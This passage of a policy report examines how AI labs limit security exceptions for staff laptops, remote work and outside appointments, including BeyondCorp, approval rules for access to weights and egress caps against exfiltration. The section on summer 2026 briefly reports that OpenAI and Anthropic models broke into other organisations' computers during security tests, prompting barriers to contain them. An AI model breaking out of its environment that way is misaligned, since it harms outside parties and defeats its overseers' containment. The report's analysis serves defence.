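A declared post is still easier to manage than an undeclared one. The company knows which university is involved and can ask about its security. It can keep the professor off projects that overlap with her students' work, and it knows whom to call if the university has a break-in. Stony Brook similarly says it can accommodate most outside activities through disclosure and coordination. A company that banned dual appointments would lose these advantages if professors took informal advisory roles at universities instead and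 didn't mention them. That seems unlikely for a well-known professor, whose post is listed on the university's website, but more plausible for a junior researcher who helps a former supervisor with a paper.

Disclosure is much less useful against stolen credentials, because a dual appointee can declare everything and still have an unprotected key on a university server. The supercomputer attacks in 2020 spread through ordinary accounts that the centres had issued, and the attackers didn't need the users to be dishonest.

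## How have AI labs tried to narrow the exceptions?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each described how they control staff access to sensitive systems. They have mostly reduced what a device or login can reach, and have said much less about who may use a personal laptop, work from home or keep a university post. Google's account, the oldest and most detailed, covers the whole company's computers and dates from before model weights were a major target.

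### Google's BeyondCorp

Companies used to trust any computer on the office network, so an intruder who took over one machine inherited that trust. *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security* reports that Google began to redesign its system after Operation Aurora, a highly sophisticated attack in 2009. Under the new system, called BeyondCorp, Google trusts its own office network no more than a café's.

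*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) explains how Google decides whether to give someone access. When an engineer opens an internal tool from a hotel, for example, the first three steps of that decision have already happened before she requests anything.

1. Google keeps an inventory of its computers and phones, which it updates continuously from more than 15 sources. Software on each device reports such things as the operating system version and the latest security scan. IT staff enter other details, including the device's owner.
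2. Each device has a certificate, a cryptographic identity that ties its records together. If someone copies the certificate to another computer, the other details won't match, and Google lowers its trust in the device.
3. A program called the Trust Inferer assigns the device a trust tier, which sets the most sensitive systems it may reach. For a high tier, Google might require an encrypted disk, working management software, the latest security patches and records that agree with each other.
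4. When the engineer opens the tool, her request goes to a gateway in front of it, such as a web proxy or an SSH server. The gateway identifies both her and her laptop.
5. A central program compares the laptop's tier with the minimum for that tool, applies any rules about the user, and returns a yes or no. The rules may require a fresh second-factor login or restrict networks that Google knows to be malicious.

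A device's access can change from one day to the next. A laptop that lacks some minor patches may lose access to the more sensitive applications but keep the rest. If it lacks a critical patch or its antivirus software reports an infection, it may reach only the services that repair it. Google can block a stolen laptop from everything. These changes usually took effect in less than a second. Google could also act before a device made a request, as it did with devices that might have been vulnerable to Stagefright, a group of flaws in Android phones.

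### Why the hotel is fine and the home computer isn't

The hotel's network hardly affects the decision, so the engineer can work there without a VPN. Her home computer fails at the first step because it has no Google certificate, management software or reliable record of its patches, so Google has no basis for giving it a tier. Google stated in its first BeyondCorp paper, in 2014, that only managed devices could use corporate applications. An employee could in principle let the company manage a personal machine, but the company would then control it much as it controls its own computers.

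BeyondCorp therefore treats two of the exceptions in opposite ways. It makes remote access the normal case and rules out most personal laptops.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more lenient in its guide to telework and BYOD, SP 800-46, last revised in 2016. NIST advises organisations to assume that outside networks are hostile and that malicious people will get hold of some devices. It suggests varying access by device. For example, a company laptop might reach most systems, an employee's own computer a limited set, and a personal phone only one or two low-risk services such as web email.

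An AI developer would have trouble deciding what counts as low-risk, because even email and team chat can expose credentials or algorithmic insights. A calendar is probably safe on a personal phone, though it can reveal who is working with whom.

BeyondCorp also takes a lot of work. Saltonstall (2018), in *Preparing for a BeyondCorp world*, told companies to begin with an authoritative list of every computer their employees use. This was difficult even for Google, where Osborn and colleagues found that a typing error, or a part that a technician moved from one laptop to another, could corrupt the records and lock out an employee. A young AI company that buys the same few laptop models for everyone would have a simpler job.

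Some of Google's older services couldn't move to the new system without policy exceptions. Google gave each exception an owner and an expiry date, and enforced both in software. This is a good defence against tolerated habits, because someone has to ask for an extension and explain why. But the exceptions also made it harder for staff to work out why the system had refused a request.

BeyondCorp doesn't stop an attacker who controls an approved laptop, or an employee who misuses one. Linwei Ding copied Google's files on a MacBook that Google had issued to him.

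### What Anthropic says about employee devices

Anthropic has published more than most AI developers about the devices its staff use. In May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its standard for models that might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In its report on the launch, Anthropic described more than 100 new security controls and listed six ways an attacker might get closer to the model's weights. The first was to compromise employees' laptops, phones and other devices.

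Anthropic buys hardware from a restricted list of vendors, manages its laptops' configuration and monitors device health. It also uses "device authorization controls", which presumably stop unknown machines from connecting to at least some services. These measures limit the use of personal laptops. But Anthropic doesn't say which services the controls cover, or whether an employee can read the team chat on a personal phone.

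Anthropic uses binary allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run on its own devices. It claims only that this, together with EDR, blocks "less sophisticated malware". An attacker can still poison an update to an approved program, or write malware as a script that an approved program runs. The fake AI tool in the Disney theft was an extension for ComfyUI, and such extensions are usually written in Python, so allowlisting might not have blocked it at a company that approved Python for its researchers.

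For remote access, Anthropic requires hardware keys and ends sessions after a set time, which it doesn't publish. It also uses "context-aware" access, which usually means that access depends on circumstances such as the device and location. Like BeyondCorp, these controls work much the same at home and in the office.

The strongest check is on the weights. An employee who needs them must use a hardware key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who has taken over a researcher's laptop therefore needs a colleague to approve the request, knowingly or not.

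This rule limits the damage from all three exceptions, but it depends on the second person paying attention. Someone who approves twenty requests a day may stop reading them. An attacker who can read the researcher's chat can write a plausible reason, or wait until she gets a real approval and use her laptop before the approval expires. Anthropic also doesn't explain how the rule works for training jobs, which may load weights many times a day without anyone opening a file by hand.

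Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, among others. Anthropic acknowledged that the standard excludes state hackers, sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has compromised. It therefore doesn't cover many of the people most likely to tamper with a laptop in a hotel room abroad. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against sophisticated insiders.

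The May 2025 report also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among Anthropic's next steps. It didn't say how many there were, or whether any belonged to researchers.

### How much an egress limit can protect

Anthropic began to cap how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights. It considered this control more unusual than its others and called the caps preliminary. The caps are meant to make copying a model so slow that someone notices before the copy is complete.

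Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy an illustrative 2-terabyte weight file (16 trillion bits) in about 4.4 hours and finish overnight. If the company limits the connection to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes about 18.5 days.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 Gb/s | Time at 10 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
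| A quarter of the weights | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| A large code repository | 500 MB | 4 seconds | 6.7 minutes |
| A training recipe | 50 KB | 0.0004 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

Whether 18.5 days is long enough depends on how quickly the company notices the theft. The intruder in Okta's support system had access for 19 days. A thief who needs only a quarter of the weights would finish in less than five days.

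The cap has to apply to the whole system, not just to each user. If every researcher may send 10 megabits per second, a thief with ten accounts can copy the full file in under two days. A shared cap must also leave room for legitimate traffic such as results, logs and charts. Anthropic found that it first had to learn how data was leaving its systems, and that this helped it detect attacks. Any route the company exempts from the cap, perhaps to send weights to a cloud partner, needs its own protection.

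At 10 megabits per second, a thief could send more than two million 50-kilobyte training recipes in a day, so a single recipe wouldn't stand out. To protect algorithmic insights, a company has to control who can open the documents and where the data can go.

Anthropic has suggested that it may eventually have to keep weights and other key assets on airgapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Researchers then couldn't reach those assets from home.

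### OpenAI's research clusters

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), published a year before Anthropic's report, describes a different way to control outgoing data. It says OpenAI's research systems block all outgoing connections except those to destinations on an approved list, so a thief who submits a job to the cluster can't simply send the weights to rented storage. A company benefits from having an egress limit as well, because the list restricts where data goes but not how much leaves. If the list includes a code-sharing site, a thief might still post a training recipe there.

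Researchers reach these systems through a VPN. They request extra permissions through a program called AccessManager, which sends each request to the people authorised to approve it. Access to storage that holds weights needs approval from more than one person and ends after a set period unless someone renews it. A stolen account without current approval therefore can't open the weights.

OpenAI also built GPT-4 into AccessManager to suggest narrower permissions. Staff in a hurry tend to ask for a broad role that covers everything, and an attacker who takes over the account gets all of that access. People still check GPT-4's suggestions.

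These controls mainly limit the danger of remote access. OpenAI didn't say whether a laptop connecting through the VPN has to belong to the company. It defended exceptions in general, arguing that research sometimes requires rapid infrastructure changes. It wrote that in some cases it is "vital to allow exceptions with appropriate compensating controls", meaning other safeguards that make up for the missing one. For example, if a researcher needs a website that the cluster blocks, the company might let her use it on an isolated machine with no weights on it.

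OpenAI tightened its rules again in 2025, according to press reports based on a Financial Times article that cited unnamed people close to the company. These people described stricter control of sensitive information and more vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The changes reportedly sped up after DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released a rival model that January. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI said the changes weren't a response to any specific breach.

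McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* says that under a policy called "information tenting", OpenAI limited who could see sensitive algorithms and where staff could discuss them. The company also used computers that never connect to the internet. Futurism added that OpenAI had installed fingerprint scanners around its offices. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI blocked outgoing connections by default, but the company had described that policy a year earlier.

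If these reports are right, tenting protects algorithmic insights better than any egress limit could, because someone who steals a researcher's laptop gets only the secrets of the projects that researcher works on. The offline computers also prevent remote access to anything stored on them. The reports don't show how much research OpenAI moved onto such machines, and researchers can still discuss what they remember in public.

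OpenAI has said little about staff devices since then. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists device risks alongside network and personnel risks but gives no rule on which devices staff may use. A rule can also take time to reach every device. When the TanStack malware arrived in May 2026, two employees' machines had not yet received OpenAI's new download settings.

### After the incidents of summer 2026

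In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. The companies then announced further restrictions on their research systems, mainly to contain the models, though some would also hinder a human thief.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger barriers between high-risk jobs and the internet. OpenAI designed them so that an attacker can't reach the internet or other internal networks by compromising a single job or supporting service. The company already blocked unapproved connections in 2024, so the new work suggests that the earlier barrier wasn't strong enough for its latest models. The strictest rules apply to jobs that involve its Astra or cyber models, so a thief who submits an ordinary-looking job from a researcher's account might face weaker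 ones.

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April, before the incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. The company also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, meaning access that stays open even when no one needs it. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work.

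OpenAI likewise said it had reduced standing privileges. This is probably the most useful of the changes for a company that allows remote work, because most stolen accounts would no longer give access to the weights. A thief would have to steal one of the few that still do, or request access and risk attracting attention.

Neither company mentioned employees' laptops, working from home or outside appointments in these announcements, and neither seems to have publicly changed its rules on them by early October 2026. The companies may have changed the rules privately, or decided that the research systems were the more urgent problem.

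### Phones, trips and borrowed computers

Companies commonly narrow exceptions in several other ways, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't say in their main accounts of their security whether they use the methods described here.

With a virtual desktop, a researcher works on a computer in the company's data centre, and her own laptop only displays the screen and sends her keystrokes. She can use a personal or university laptop without saving company files on it, and the company can block copying and pasting between the two computers. This suits contractors, who may have several clients, and professors who don't want to carry a second laptop. But malware on the laptop can still record the screen and the keyboard, and it may be able to type commands while she is logged in. A virtual desktop is therefore safest on a laptop the company manages, although researchers who have such a laptop have the least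 need for a virtual desktop.

A company can use a work profile on employees' phones, which is a separate area for work apps that the employer controls. The employer can require a screen lock, stop people from copying work messages into personal apps, and erase the work area if the phone goes missing. It can't see the owner's photos or private messages, so employees have less reason to object. iPhones offer a similar separation. A work profile limits how personal phones are used more than it protects against a skilled attacker, because someone who takes full control of the phone may be able to read both the work and personal areas. It also doesn't stop a researcher from mistakenly approving a login she didn't start.

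A loaner laptop limits what a border search or hotel thief can find. The company lends the traveller a clean machine with only the files she needs, then wipes it when she returns. Some implants can survive a wipe, so the company might retire laptops that have been to the riskiest places. The loaner does little good if the traveller can still reach everything by logging in with her usual account, so the company should also reduce her permissions for the trip.

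Device attestation narrows the exceptions for both remote access and personal laptops, and Google combines it with short sessions. Osborn and colleagues explain that Google checks more often that the user is present when the device is allowed to access more sensitive data. If the company's software doesn't support a researcher's preferred version of Linux and someone agrees to waive attestation, that creates a new exception.

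Professors with two jobs need separate accounts for each, with different passwords and SSH keys. The company can block automatic forwarding of company email and refuse logins from university machines. It can also limit the professor's account to her current projects and make it expire at the end of each term unless a manager renews it. A professor who moves from active work to an occasional advisory role would then lose access even if no one remembered to remove it.

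Separate accounts don't limit what a researcher with a dual academic appointment tells her students. Keeping her off projects that overlap with her students' work would help, but it may make her less useful to the company.

### What the companies haven't published

Google DeepMind and Meta have made broader promises. In July 2023 Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies told the White House that they would give access to unreleased model weights only to people whose jobs require it, and would set up programmes to detect insider threats. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends stronger security for models with more dangerous capabilities, using levels based on RAND's. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in 2025, only a core research team may access a high-risk model, which Meta promises to protect against hacking.

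Neither framework specifies whether a researcher on that team may work from home or use her own phone. BeyondCorp partly answers this for Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google, but Osborn and colleagues wrote about corporate systems in general, not AI training clusters.

| Developer | Staff devices | Remote access | Outside posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Managed laptops and approved software; no stated rule on personal devices | Hardware keys and session limits; no stated rule on where staff may work | No stated security terms |
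| OpenAI | Recognises device risks; no stated rule on personal devices | VPN to research systems; no stated rule on where staff may work | No stated security terms |
| Google | Managed devices with trust tiers | Allowed from any ordinary network if the user and device qualify | No stated security terms for DeepMind |
| Meta | No stated rule in its framework | No stated rule in its framework | Public support for dual appointments, without security terms |

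The companies may have rules even where this table is blank. Most employers keep their staff policies private, and a developer has good reason not to tell attackers which devices it checks. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it removed some details from the public version partly for this reason, though all its full-time employees can read the complete version. OpenAI also withheld the details of how it detects intruders.

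Still, outsiders cannot judge how tightly a company controls its exceptions, because of secrecy. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for gaps in developers' public documents as part of a study of how companies use AI agents internally. They found a good deal about access controls and monitoring, but no named person or team responsible for writing the access policy. They cautioned that companies may have such people and not disclose them.

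A developer could reveal more without helping a thief. It could publish how many exceptions are open, how long they usually last and how many have passed their expiry date, while keeping names and technical details private. In 2025, Anthropic planned to improve its figures on how quickly it resolves exceptions.
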